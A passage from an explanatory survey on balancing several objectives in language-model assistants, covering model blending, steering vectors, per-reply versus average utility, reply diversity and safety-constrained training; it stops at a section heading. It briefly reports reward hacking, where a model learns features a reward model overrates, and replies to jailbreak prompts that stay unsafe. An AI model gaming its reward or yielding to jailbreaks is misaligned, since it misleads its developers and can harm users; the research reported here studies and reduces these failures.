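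Switching also achieves the right-hand side if the assistant picks each expert with probability λ. So the hypothesis implies that the blend does at least as well as switching on every average. In the running example, c would then be 5 or higher, and a steady blend would be at least as good as switching for any user with increasing, concave utility, whichever criterion applies. The range from 3 to 5 matters only where the hypothesis fails.

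It held in their experiments. In one, they trained two experts from LLaMA-7b, a small language model of the time, to summarise news, rewarding one for completeness and the other for factual accuracy. The blends' average rewards were above the straight line between the experts' averages, and close to those of models trained separately for each trade-off. They found the same pattern for answers to technical questions, film reviews and assistant replies.

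These results are for small models from 2023, with rewards that didn't always conflict much. In the assistant task, for example, all the reward models judged whether an answer was adequate. Training experts for opposite styles may move their weights further apart, and the argument for blending weakens as that distance grows.

Later methods try to improve on the plain average. *LiNeS*, by Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), scales each expert's changes by layer depth. It multiplies the changes in the first layer by α and increases the multiplier evenly to α + β in the last layer. Wang and colleagues reason that early layers contain general features that all tasks share, so large changes there make experts interfere with each other. In tests on image classifiers, scaling a fine-tuned model this way barely changed its accuracy on its own task (from 90.5% to 90.3%). Its accuracy on seven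 other tasks rose from 38% to 48%, almost back to the level before fine-tuning. They report that the method also improves blends of language models trained on different rewards.

According to Lee and colleagues, the 2025 method Bone Soups trains each expert on a skewed combination of rewards, such as 80% brevity and 20% thoroughness, rather than on a single reward, and adjusts the blending coefficients to match. Another method, multi-objective decoding, mixes the experts' next-token predictions instead of their parameters, but it has to run every expert for every token.

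Lee and colleagues object to all such methods because they use a rule to assemble the intermediate trade-offs after training, without optimising them during training. They report that their own method, which puts the weights in the prompt, gave the best front on most of their tasks after 8.95 GPU hours of training, less than half of what any alternative they tested needed.

Kim and colleagues keep a small portfolio of separate models instead of blending them, and they prove an upper limit on the portfolio's size. If a user cares about average levels, switching between these models can achieve any average between theirs without further training. Switching at random doesn't help a user who cares about each reply, because no mixture is worth more to that user than the best model in it.

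A portfolio of this kind may also leave out the model that the second user wants. Kim and colleagues choose models by their weighted sums, and a blend with c between 3 and 5 never has the highest weighted sum. Their method would therefore not select such a blend, even though it ranks above both experts under the per-reply criterion.

### What averages over test prompts hide

Studies of blending, like the other evaluations of steering methods, measure average results. Rame and colleagues plot average rewards over test samples, and their main text doesn't report how much the rewards for single replies vary around those averages.

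A real blend's scores vary from reply to reply, although we have so far assumed that they don't. Suppose blend A scores (10, 2) on half of its replies and (2, 10) on the other half, while blend B always scores (4.5, 4.5). Blend A averages (6, 6), which is well above the line between the experts, and blend B is below the line. But with the logarithmic utility, each of A's replies is worth log 20 and each of B's is worth log 20.25. B is therefore slightly better by the per-reply criterion, even though a developer who saw only the plot of averages would reject it.

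A blend like A would in effect switch between two styles on its own, depending on the message. The recipe allows this because the coefficients change the parameters by the same amount for every message but change some replies more than others.

Research shows that steering vectors, such as the one Kirk and colleagues added to a model's activations to make it warmer, can have uneven effects. To find a steering vector, researchers take questions with two possible answers, only one of which shows the desired behaviour. They record the model's activations for each answer and average the differences between the pairs.

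In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested this method on 40 datasets with two models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. For each question, they measured how the model's preference for the desired answer changed as they increased the strength of the vector. The effect varied widely within every dataset, and in several datasets the preference moved in the wrong direction for almost half of the questions. Sometimes the effects formed two clusters, one on each side of zero. Tan and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had mostly looked at aggregate behaviour and may therefore have been too optimistic.

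Part of the variation came from irrelevant details. The models were often easier to steer when the desired answer had a particular label, such as "A" or "Yes", even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7b and 36 datasets. They built vectors from seven types of prompt, all of which had a positive effect on average. But about a third of the samples moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. The vectors worked best when the activation differences for individual examples pointed in similar directions. If the directions varied widely, the average difference described few of the examples well.

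*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) highlights another finding by Tan and colleagues, that vectors carry over best to new prompts if the model already shows the behaviour without steering. Steering may therefore be least reliable for the users who most need the model's behaviour to change.

This evidence applies to blends only by analogy. Both techniques add a fixed quantity and rely on the model responding roughly linearly, but blending changes parameters, while the technique in these studies changes activations. The studies also used small, old models and measured the preference between two short answers rather than the quality of a full reply. A shift in the wrong direction doesn't always change which answer the model gives. Still, the average effect could be positive even when a third of inputs shifted the wrong way, so a good average for a blend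 is weak evidence about its individual replies.

### Measuring each reply against the user's goal

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) took another approach in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, calculating the error for each output before averaging. They asked models to rewrite texts with requests such as "make this harder to read and a little longer", and scored the results on reading difficulty, formality, vocabulary variety and length. Each request corresponds to a target score vector, and the steering error is the straight-line distance from that target to the rewritten text's scores.

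As in the earlier formality example, misses in opposite directions can't cancel out. With a target of (5, 5), each of the coin-tossing assistant's replies misses by about 5.7, and each balanced reply misses by 1.4. Setting u to the negative of this distance gives a per-reply criterion with concave utility.

Chang and colleagues also split each error into two parts. Miscalibration means that the text moved too far or not far enough in the requested direction. Side effects are movements at right angles to that direction, as when a request for harder text also makes the text more formal.

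The experiment used 64 texts with 32 goals each. The median error of Llama-3.3-70B was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen levels. Larger models were better calibrated but still had strong side effects. Llama-3.3-70B did worse when a request went against a common correlation, such as harder but less formal text (0.535), than when it followed one (0.404). A request for replies that are both brief and thorough also goes against a common correlation.

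Generating several rewrites and keeping the closest one lowered the median error, but by at most 0.031 for each doubling of the number of attempts. Reinforcement learning on the steering error worked better. In a simpler test with only reading difficulty and formality, it reduced the mean error of an 8-billion-parameter model from 0.300 to 0.119. The standard deviation fell only from 0.150 to 0.135. Because errors can't be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean implies that a minority of rewrites still have large errors.

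Low side effects can also be misleading. Before this training, the model copied the source text in 13% of cases, which avoids side effects but ignores the request. Scoring the whole distance to the target catches this failure.

Each request stands alone, so the results can't show whether one rewrite makes up for another. The scores also come from formulas such as word counts, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. But a developer could use the same approach to compare a blend with switching. The test replies already have score vectors, so the developer only has to apply u to each vector and then average the resulting utilities.

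### Choosing the blend by its replies

The recipe of Rame and colleagues already allows this. They select coefficients by the user's reward on validation samples, and that reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. A developer could, for example, generate replies with 21 different blends and keep the one with the highest average of u(r). However, their theoretical guarantee that some blend is optimal assumes that the user's reward is linear and that the blends cover the Pareto front. With a non-linear reward, the best available blend may be worse than a model trained directly for that reward.

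*GRIP* (2026) describes a method that trains the coefficients themselves on a non-linear reward to shorten a model's reasoning. At each step, the current blend generates several responses to the same question. Wrong responses get a reward of zero, and correct ones get a higher reward the shorter they are relative to the other correct ones. Training then adjusts the coefficients to make responses with above-average rewards more likely.

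This reward gives no credit to a short wrong answer, whereas a weighted sum of correctness and brevity would give some. The reward applies to each response before averaging, so the method is close to the per-reply criterion, but not identical, because a response's reward depends on the others in its group. If every response in the group is wrong, all the rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

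### Comparing whole distributions of scores

These methods require a known utility function. If the developer doesn't know it, comparing the whole distribution of scores can still rule out some models. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) develop this idea in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, starting from first-order stochastic dominance. For a single attribute, model X dominates model Y if X has at least as high a chance as Y of exceeding every possible score z:

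P(X > z) ≥ P(Y > z) for all z.

Anyone whose utility increases with the score can then choose X over Y, whatever the curvature of their utility. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues extend the idea to several attributes and call this ESR dominance. They also present an algorithm that learns a set of policies to offer a user whose utility is still unknown.

Two lotteries show why averages aren't enough. The first gives (4, 3) or (2, 3) with equal probability. The second gives (1, 3) with probability 0.9 and (10, 2) with probability 0.1. If a user's utility is the sum of the squares of the two values, applying it to the averages gives 18 for the first lottery and 12.02 for the second. Applying it to each outcome and then averaging gives 19 and 19.4. A developer who discarded the second lottery because both its averages are lower would have removed the option this user prefers.

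Dominance is a safe but weak test. For any c between 1 and 9, neither the steady blend nor the coin-tossing assistant dominates the other, because a user who cares mostly about the lower of the two scores prefers the blend, while a user who cares mostly about the higher one prefers switching. The developer therefore has to keep both and find out more about the user.

### A library of utility functions

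Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this for language models in *UC-MOA*. They first create a library of non-linear utility functions, each a small neural network. The networks' weights are nonnegative, so a higher score never lowers utility, and the functions are trained to differ from each other in both value and slope.

The next step is to label each training reply with the function under which it has the highest percentile rank. Each function in the library gives every reply a value, and the reply's percentile rank is based on how that value compares with those of the other replies. For example, suppose the library contains the product of a reply's scores and the sum of their squares, and the data consist of a terse, an exhaustive and a balanced reply. The balanced reply gets the product's label because its product is 16, while the other two have a product of 9. The other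 two get the label for the sum of squares because theirs is 82, while the balanced reply's is 32.

The model then learns to write the reply given the message and the label. Later it generates its own replies, which are labelled the same way, and trains on the best ones. A user whose label is the product should therefore get balanced replies. Cheng and colleagues report that the method satisfied users better than existing methods in a user study and achieved better Pareto fronts.

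The method applies utility to single replies, but it doesn't fully implement the per-reply criterion. Percentile ranks preserve the order of the replies but not the size of the differences between them. The product and its logarithm would therefore always give a reply the same percentile, although they lead to different evaluations of the erratic assistant that alternates between (9, 9) and (1, 1). Labels based on ranks can't distinguish a user who would accept this gamble from one who wouldn't.

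To match a new user with a function, the developer can ask the user to rate a few example replies and choose the function that best fits the ratings. Most people find this easier than stating numerical weights. But Ana and Ben, who differ only in whether they average before or after applying utility, would give every example the same rating. The developer would therefore choose the same function for both and send them balanced replies, although Ben would be happier with a mixture of terse and exhaustive ones.

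## Variety among replies

Ben would be happier with a mixture of terse and exhaustive replies, but an assistant can mix them in several ways. With random variation, it might answer the same message tersely one day and exhaustively the next, by chance. With fitted variation, it might answer simple questions tersely and hard ones exhaustively. With a set of drafts, it might offer a terse and an exhaustive draft together and let Ben pick. People call all of these "diversity", and they can produce the same scores, but whether they help the user depends on different things.

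### Random variation

Someone who asks how to descale a coffee machine twice, in the same words, may get a paragraph the first time and a page the second. If utility applies to each reply, Jensen's inequality implies that such variation lowers expected utility when the utility function is concave and raises it when the function is convex. If utility applies to the average over many replies, the variation has no effect as long as the mean stays the same.

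In practice, changing how much replies vary often changes their average utility too. Developers control random variation mainly through temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less probable. High temperatures tend to produce incoherent text, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Hivemind*, and incoherent text lowers the average.

Attribute scores also miss much of what people mean by variety. A user who asks ten times for a horse's name could get ten different names in replies that are equally brief and thorough. The three criteria would show no variation unless the attributes included originality or something similar.

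### How much models repeat themselves

Most research on output diversity concerns content. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations and drew 50 replies from each model to each request. They compared the replies using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts that mean nearly the same thing have a similarity near 1. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

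Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, object that these similarities need a better comparison. Two replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. A similarity of 0.8 is therefore less extreme than it looks next to the figure of about 0.11 for replies to unrelated requests. Pairs in the original data still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some repetition remains after this correction. In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the unrelated pairs a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline.

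Nobody in this dispute has a good sample of human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 90% of the original replies about time that they could examine compared it to a river, but this is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. They tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Embeddings also capture length poorly, which matters to a developer who cares about brevity and thoroughness. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared embedding similarity with 24 other measures. Its correlation with similarity in length was only 0.075, so two replies can have nearly the same embedding even if one is far longer. The paper also measured length directly in 18 models. Two replies to the same prompt differed by 486 characters on average if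 they came from the same model, and by 1,511 if they came from different models. The user of an assistant that switches at random between models like these would therefore see reply length vary much more than with any one of the models.

Differences between models have been growing. Qiu and colleagues compared releases from five families of open models between 2024 and 2026. Replies by the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while replies by different models became less alike on 14 of 21. The difference in reply length between models grew by about a third. Model sizes also changed over the period, and the study did not include the largest commercial models, so the trend may not hold for every assistant.

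Repetition across 50 samples may not matter to someone who sends a message once and reads one reply. It matters when the user comes back for more ideas, or when many people rely on the same few models. The second case is the main worry behind the Hivemind study, but no criterion for a single user's utility measures the variety available to a population.

### Variation fitted to the message

Suppose half of a user's questions are simple and need a thoroughness of 2, while the other half are hard and need an 8. The user's loss on each reply is the squared difference between the reply's thoroughness and what the question needs. The table compares three assistants, again with made-up numbers.

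| Assistant | Simple questions | Hard questions | Average thoroughness | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 2 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Steady | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Random | 2 or 8 | 2 or 8 | 5 | 18 |

For both the fitted and the random assistant, half of the replies score 2 and half score 8, so a developer who looks at the scores without the messages can't tell the best assistant from the worst. If the developer treats the spread as a fault and trains the model to score 5 every time, the random assistant's loss halves, but the fitted assistant's rises from 0 to 9. Questions about a train time and a tax return then both get three paragraphs.

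The loss is the variance among replies to the same message plus the squared distance between their average and what the user needs. The steady assistant's loss is 9, all from the squared distance. The random assistant's loss is 18, because its replies also have a variance of 9. Developers should reduce the variance among replies to the same message, but users often need replies to differ from one message to another.

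The average-level criterion can't distinguish these assistants, because all three average 5. The simplest per-reply criterion uses the same u for every message. If u is the square root of thoroughness, the steady assistant ranks first and the other two tie. The fitted assistant can rank first only if u depends on the message x as well as the scores, which makes the criterion E[u(r, x)]. The steering error of Chang and colleagues works this way, since each rewriting request has its own target.

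Fitted variation can also make the criteria disagree when utility is linear. A user might want only brevity for half of all messages and only thoroughness for the rest, so the weights are (1, 0) or (0, 1). An assistant that picks the right expert for each message always scores 9 on the quality that matters, while the coin-tossing assistant scores 5 on average. Both have average scores of (5, 5), and the average weights are (0.5, 0.5), so a calculation from averages gives 5 for both. The 4-point difference for the first assistant is the covariance between the weights and the scores. With linear utility, averaging is harmless only if the same weights apply to every message.

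### Weights that depend on the prompt

Most users won't set new weights for each message, so the assistant has to infer them. In *Preference Orchestrator*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a small network, called an adapter, to do this. They take replies that people preferred to an alternative and score each one on several attributes. A softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, with higher-scoring attributes getting more weight. At a softmax temperature of 1, scores of 2 and 1 become weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The adapter learns to predict these weights from the message alone, and the language model trains on the weighted sum they define.

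Liu and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter model, using four attributes: instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. GPT-4o judged the replies. The table's last column gives the best result on each benchmark among the other methods they tested, none of which combines attribute rewards with weights.

| Benchmark | Fixed equal weights | Weights per prompt | Best other method |
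|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, win rate adjusted for length | 44.8% | 50.4% | 40.8% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 44.2% | 63.5% | 62.0% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.20 | 7.93 | 7.97 |

The gain over fixed weights is large, but the fixed-weight model was a weak baseline on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, where supervised fine-tuning without reward models reached 48.5% and 7.71. Prompt-dependent weights clearly beat the best other methods only on AlpacaEval 2. Liu and colleagues also offer a theorem on the superiority of adaptive weights. As printed, it gives a lower bound on how far each approach falls short of the optimum, which can't show that the adaptive approach comes close to it, so the support for the method comes from the experiments.

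None of the four attributes is brevity, so the results don't show that the adapter can distinguish questions that need one line from those that need a page. The softmax step also compares scores across attributes, which makes sense only if the reward models use comparable scales. Because the adapter fits the weights to the message but not to the person, a user who wants short answers even to hard questions would get the trade-off that annotators tended to prefer.

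### Several drafts at once

Sometimes the message doesn't reveal what the user wants. "How do I descale my coffee machine?" could come from someone at the sink who just wants the steps or from someone who wants to understand the process. Suppose that, as before, the user wants only brevity half the time and only thoroughness the other half, but now the assistant can't tell which. The values below follow from the made-up scores in the running example, and no study has measured them.

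| Offer | User wants brevity | User wants thoroughness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One balanced draft | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One draft from a random expert | 9 or 1 | 1 or 9 | 5 |
| Both experts' drafts | 9 | 9 | 9, before the cost of reading two |

The user takes the better draft and ignores the other, so the value of the set is the average of the *highest* utility in it, which here is 9. Neither the per-reply nor the average-level criterion gives this value, because both count the unused draft. Averaging the utilities of the two drafts gives (9 + 1)/2 = 5, whichever attribute the user wants. Averaging their scores first gives (5, 5), which is also worth 5.

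For the same reason, a developer can't score the drafts one at a time. If the set already contains the terse draft, the exhaustive one adds 4 points and a second terse one adds nothing. A balanced draft adds nothing to a set that contains both experts' drafts, although it might be the best single draft for another user. Kim and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole models, choosing a portfolio that contains a good model for each user.

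The effort of reading a second draft limits the advantage. If it lowers the user's utility by c points, the two drafts together are worth 9 − c, so they beat a random expert only if c is below 4. If the assistant can guess correctly with probability q, one draft is worth 9q + (1 − q), or 1 + 8q, and two drafts are better only if c is below 8(1 − q). For an assistant that is right 90% of the time, that limit is 0.8.

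*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that among 5,000 users in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, 36.0% preferred concise replies, 49.9% preferred expansive ones and 14.1% had no clear preference. An assistant that knew nothing about its user and always guessed "expansive" would be right for about 58% of the users with a preference. In the example, its single draft would be worth about 5.6 points, and a second draft would be worth adding if its drawbacks came to less than about 3.4 points. These figures describe differences between people, so an assistant that remembers its user should soon do better than 58%.

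One could object that two drafts on one screen are really a single long reply. The person at the sink asked for six words and got six words followed by three pages. But if the short draft comes first and the long one stays folded until the user opens it, the long draft barely inconveniences someone who wants brevity.

Useful drafts also have to differ in the right way, and replies sampled separately from one model often don't. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) prompted one model to write several replies together and make them represent diverse values, so that annotators could choose between those values. Each reply still had to make sense alone. A developer could ask for a terse and an exhaustive draft in the same way.

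### A user with limited patience

In the coffee example, the user needs one good draft. Someone who wants names for a horse or ideas for a story may instead benefit from every new suggestion. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *NoveltyBench* around such a user. After each reply, the user asks for another with probability p, called patience, and otherwise stops. A reply that is equivalent to an earlier one has no value. For k replies, the utility is

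utilityₖ = (1 − p)/(1 − pᵏ) × (n₁u₁ + p n₂u₂ + p² n₃u₃ + … + pᵏ⁻¹ nₖuₖ),

where uᵢ is the quality of reply i on a scale from 1 to 10, and nᵢ is 1 if the reply is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The fraction at the front keeps the maximum at 10. Zhang and colleagues set p to 0.8 and k to 10. A model that gives the same perfect reply ten times then scores only 2.24, while ten different perfect replies score 10. If p is 0, only the first reply counts, and the repetitive model scores 10 as well.

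Zhang and colleagues count two replies as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. They trained a classifier to apply this rule. Its accuracy on 100 test pairs was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so small differences in measured variety between models mean little. They regard differences in length and tone as trivial, so many terse and exhaustive drafts would count as the same. That is reasonable when a user wants a name for a horse, but the length of the reply matters to the person at the sink.

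The study tested 20 models, all from early 2025 or before, on 1,100 prompts. GPT-4o averaged 2.88 distinct replies out of ten and scored 3.27 for utility, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 and scored 2.36. The small Llama-3.2-1B was the most varied, with 6.74 distinct replies, but its utility was only 2.81 because many of them were poor. Gemma-2-2b had the highest utility, at 4.63.

Models gave much more varied replies when their earlier answers stayed in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues kept those answers there and asked for a different one each time, and three leading models then roughly matched the variety of eight human writers, all of whom were also authors on the paper. A system prompt that asked for unique answers helped only slightly. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly found that a prompt casting the model as a startling poet spread the embeddings out widely, with no significant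 increase in the number of distinct ideas. A developer who wants a varied set of drafts should probably generate each one with the earlier ones in the conversation.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't address how much variety users want. They give the example of asking which car to buy. A group of people would name many cars, but one person asked repeatedly would probably name the same car each time. People would have little confidence in an adviser whose recommendation changed from day to day.

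### Planned variety and chosen variety

Research on shopping suggests that users would ask for too much variety if a developer asked them how much they want. In Itamar Simonson's *The Effect of Purchase Quantity and Timing on Variety-Seeking Behavior* (1990), people received a snack on each of three days. Among those who chose all three snacks in advance, 64% picked three different ones, compared with only 9% of those who chose each snack on the day.

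Read and Loewenstein (1995), in *Diversification Bias*, repeated the experiment with university students who received one snack a week. Those who chose in advance picked 2.27 different kinds on average, compared with 1.61 for those who chose each week. The researchers later asked the students who had chosen in advance whether they would prefer a different snack that day. Of the 37 who changed their minds at least once, 31 wanted less variety than they had planned. They couldn't swap their snacks, so they had little reason to claim a change of mind.

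Students who tasted all the snacks before choosing planned just as much variety, so uncertainty about the snacks didn't explain the result. Read and Loewenstein favour two other explanations. The first, time contraction, is that people underestimate how much a week's gap restores their appetite for a favourite. The second, choice bracketing, is that people who make several choices together treat them as a package that ought to be mixed. In support of time contraction, people planning three hypothetical weekly snacks chose less variety if they had just planned for three consecutive days (1.90 kinds) than if they planned for the weeks first (2.17).

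Shopping records show a related pattern outside the laboratory. Simonson and Winer (1992), in *The Influence of Purchase Quantity and Display Format on Consumer Preference*, found that people who buy more yogurt at once are more likely to include flavours they don't usually buy.

Short replies don't fill people up as snacks do, but choice bracketing doesn't depend on appetite. If users are asked on a settings page how many of their next ten replies should be short, many will probably choose a mixture, even if they would choose a short reply nearly every time when choosing one at a time. Students who only predicted their later choices predicted less variety than those who chose in advance picked. A developer who has to ask ahead of time should therefore ask users what they expect to choose, not what they want to schedule.

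The same bias should make us cautious about what users say they want from a varied assistant. In *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), 16 people compared replies from four systems. Half said they would want to use the most divergent system for creative projects, and only one person chose the standard system. The researchers had already explained how to detect the consensus among ordinary replies, which may have encouraged these answers, and they did not measure which systems people used later.

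There is weak evidence that repetition lowers user satisfaction in actual conversations. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026) measures how often an assistant repeated tactics, such as offering reassurance, in 69 supportive conversations. More repetition went with lower ratings on all four measures of satisfaction, but only the link with willingness to use the assistant again was statistically significant. The paper attributes this pattern to repetition, but difficult conversations could also both lead an assistant to repeat itself and leave people dissatisfied.

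The bias also affects the choice test for finding a user's criterion. In that test, the user chooses between a mixed session and a steady one, each presented as a package. If people favour mixtures when they plan, the mixed session will look too attractive, and Ana may answer like Ben.

Daily choices avoid this problem. Suppose the assistant offers a terse (9, 1), an exhaustive (1, 9) and a balanced (4, 4) draft each day, in response to similar messages. Ana always takes the balanced draft, since 16 is more than 9. Ben also takes it on the first day, if he considers only the next reply. On the second day, a terse draft would bring his totals to (13, 5), with a product of 65, while another balanced one would bring them to (8, 8), with a product of 64. From then on he chooses only terse and exhaustive drafts, each making up for the one before. A user who keeps choosing the balanced draft is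 therefore probably like Ana, whatever mixture they asked for in advance.

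## Rare very bad and very good replies

In the running example, the worst reply only wastes the user's time. But some replies, such as a wrong assurance that two drugs are safe together, do real damage, and a few are worth more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Both kinds are rare, so they barely change an average, and a developer who looks only at averages can miss them.

### Unsafe replies behind a safe average

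Developers often train an assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping its harmfulness below a limit. A cost model, which works like a reward model, gives each reply a harmfulness score C, and a reply counts as safe if C is zero or less. Safe RLHF, a widely used method from 2023, applies the limit to the average, so training only has to achieve E[C] ≤ 0. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

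In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give a small example of what this permits. A model's replies to two messages have costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though its second reply is unsafe. They call this safety compensation. In effect, a very harmless reply to one person makes up for dangerous instructions to another.

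Their remedy is to replace C with max(C, 0), which leaves positive costs alone and sets negative ones to zero. In the example, the average becomes (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, and it can reach zero only if every reply is safe. Training then maximises the average of

R − λ max(C, 0),

where R is helpfulness and λ is the weight of the penalty. A safe reply affects training only through its helpfulness, while an unsafe one also incurs a penalty. The weight λ grows for as long as the model keeps producing unsafe replies, up to a cap.

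This is a per-reply criterion with a concave utility function, because the penalty applies to each reply before averaging. But above the limit the penalty is proportional to the cost, so one reply with a cost of 10 counts the same as ten replies with a cost of 1. A user who fears the single worst reply would want a penalty that grows faster than the cost, such as the square of max(C, 0).

Peng and colleagues tested the method on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B. The last column of the table comes from a different set of prompts, many of them malicious, with GPT-4o as the judge.

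| Model and training | Average cost | Replies within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before safety training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, limit on the average | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, rectified penalty | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, before safety training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, limit on the average | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
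| Llama3.2-3B, rectified penalty | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With a limit on the average, the Llama model's average ended up almost seven points below the limit, but 23% of its replies were still above it. The rectified penalty slightly raised the models' helpfulness scores, while the limit on the average lowered them.

In an appendix, Peng and colleagues test a model that meets the average limit before training starts. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, although many of its replies were unsafe. In the last steps of training, about a third of the 128 replies in each batch were still unsafe under the average limit, compared with only a few under the rectified penalty. The average limit does not push a model to improve its unsafe replies if the model already satisfies the limit.

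The cost model used in training also produced the first two columns of results, which probably makes every method look better than it is. The lower figures from GPT-4o suggest this, although its prompts were also different. The Alpaca-7B comparison used a Safe RLHF model that its developers had already published, so the penalty may not be the only difference between the two rows.

### Is a limit on every reply too brittle?

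Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, also use a rectified penalty but apply it to the average cost. Their penalty is λ max(E[C] − d, 0), where d is the limit. In a short remark, they argue against enforcing the limit on each sample because that would require a worst-case constraint over all possible replies and lead to "brittle max-violation optimization".

The objection is sound against a literal ban. A language model gives almost every string of tokens some tiny probability, so no ordinary model is certain to give only safe replies. Peng and colleagues call the search for a model that is "notoriously challenging (if not impossible)". Training on only the worst violation would also be fragile, since one error in the cost model's output could determine the whole update.

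But the rectified penalty of Peng and colleagues averages the violations in a batch, so one misjudged reply has limited influence, and their training runs with five random seeds reduced the number of unsafe replies. Pandit and colleagues don't report any training run with a per-reply penalty, so their remark about brittleness is a conjecture. They use a per-reply penalty themselves when a scoring rule picks the best of ten drafts from the model. They note that, by Jensen's inequality, the average of the per-reply penalties is at least as large as the penalty on the average, so the per-reply penalty is more cautious.

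The better argument for their method is how they measure cost. Their cost model estimates the probability that a reply is unsafe, so C lies between 0 and 1. If these estimates are accurate, the average cost is the expected share of unsafe replies, which a user who cares about each reply would also want to keep low. A harmless reply can no longer build up a large surplus, but it can still offset an unsafe one to some extent unless the limit is close to zero. With a limit of 0.5, for example, replies with costs of 0.01 and 0.95 average 0.48 and pass.

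The paper lists training limits of −0.4 and −0.5, and a cost between 0 and 1 always exceeds them. If the minus signs are correct, the penalty never switches off, and training maximises a weighted sum of helpfulness and the probability of harm. The per-reply and average-level criteria give the same result for such a sum, so it would not matter which level the penalty is applied at.

Pandit and colleagues found that a strict penalty, with λ fixed at 30, made all replies safe but many of them much less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many replies to jailbreak prompts, which people design to get around a model's safeguards, stayed unsafe. These results came from a penalty on the average, so they aren't an argument against applying the penalty to each reply.

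### Diminishing returns within each reply

The rectified penalty treats all safe replies alike. A smoother alternative comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They start from an ordinary reward model, choose a reference score r_ref for each message and train the assistant on

u = log σ(r − r_ref).

Here σ(r − r_ref) is the predicted probability that people prefer the reply to a reference reply. Well below the reference score, u rises almost linearly with r, and above it u levels off towards zero, so u is a concave per-reply utility function. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness, they used a score that about 85% of the untrained model's replies fall below.

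Suppose people prefer one reply to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. The usual training method maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. With a penalty weight of 1, training multiplies the odds of the second reply relative to the first by the exponential of the difference in their scores. The raw scores are log 99 ≈ 4.60 and log 999 ≈ 6.91 above the reference, so the odds grow tenfold. With the transformed scores, they grow by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already good, few people would notice the difference between these replies, and the reward model may not reliably detect it either.

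The transformation also limits how much a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another. Suppose one reply beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the odds multiply to 81 in both cases (9 × 9 and about 0.82 × 99). Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first reply and about 0.45 for the second, so training favours the first by a factor of about 1.8. If people judge the two attributes independently, each product is the probability that the reply is good on both.

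The same curve limits how much an excellent reply can make up for a mediocre one. Suppose an assistant gives one reply that beats the reference 99.9% of the time and another that beats it only 50% of the time. Averaging the raw scores rates this pair as highly as two replies that each beat the reference about 97% of the time, while averaging the transformed scores lowers that figure to about 71%.

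Wang and colleagues trained a small Google model on raw scores and on transformed scores, then compared versions that had moved about equally far from the original. Training on transformed scores led to fewer very low rewards and fewer very high ones. They interpret the drop in very high rewards as a reduction in reward hacking, in which a model learns features that the reward model overrates. The model trained on raw scores overused lists and advice to consult a professional, and the transformation reduced both. It also led to better results when a separate reward model and a language-model judge evaluated the replies.

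The curve comes from defining "good" as better than the reference, not from what users value. It suits a user who wants every reply to be good enough, but one who hopes for an occasional brilliant reply might regret losing the highest scores, if those scores were genuine.

### Training on the worst replies

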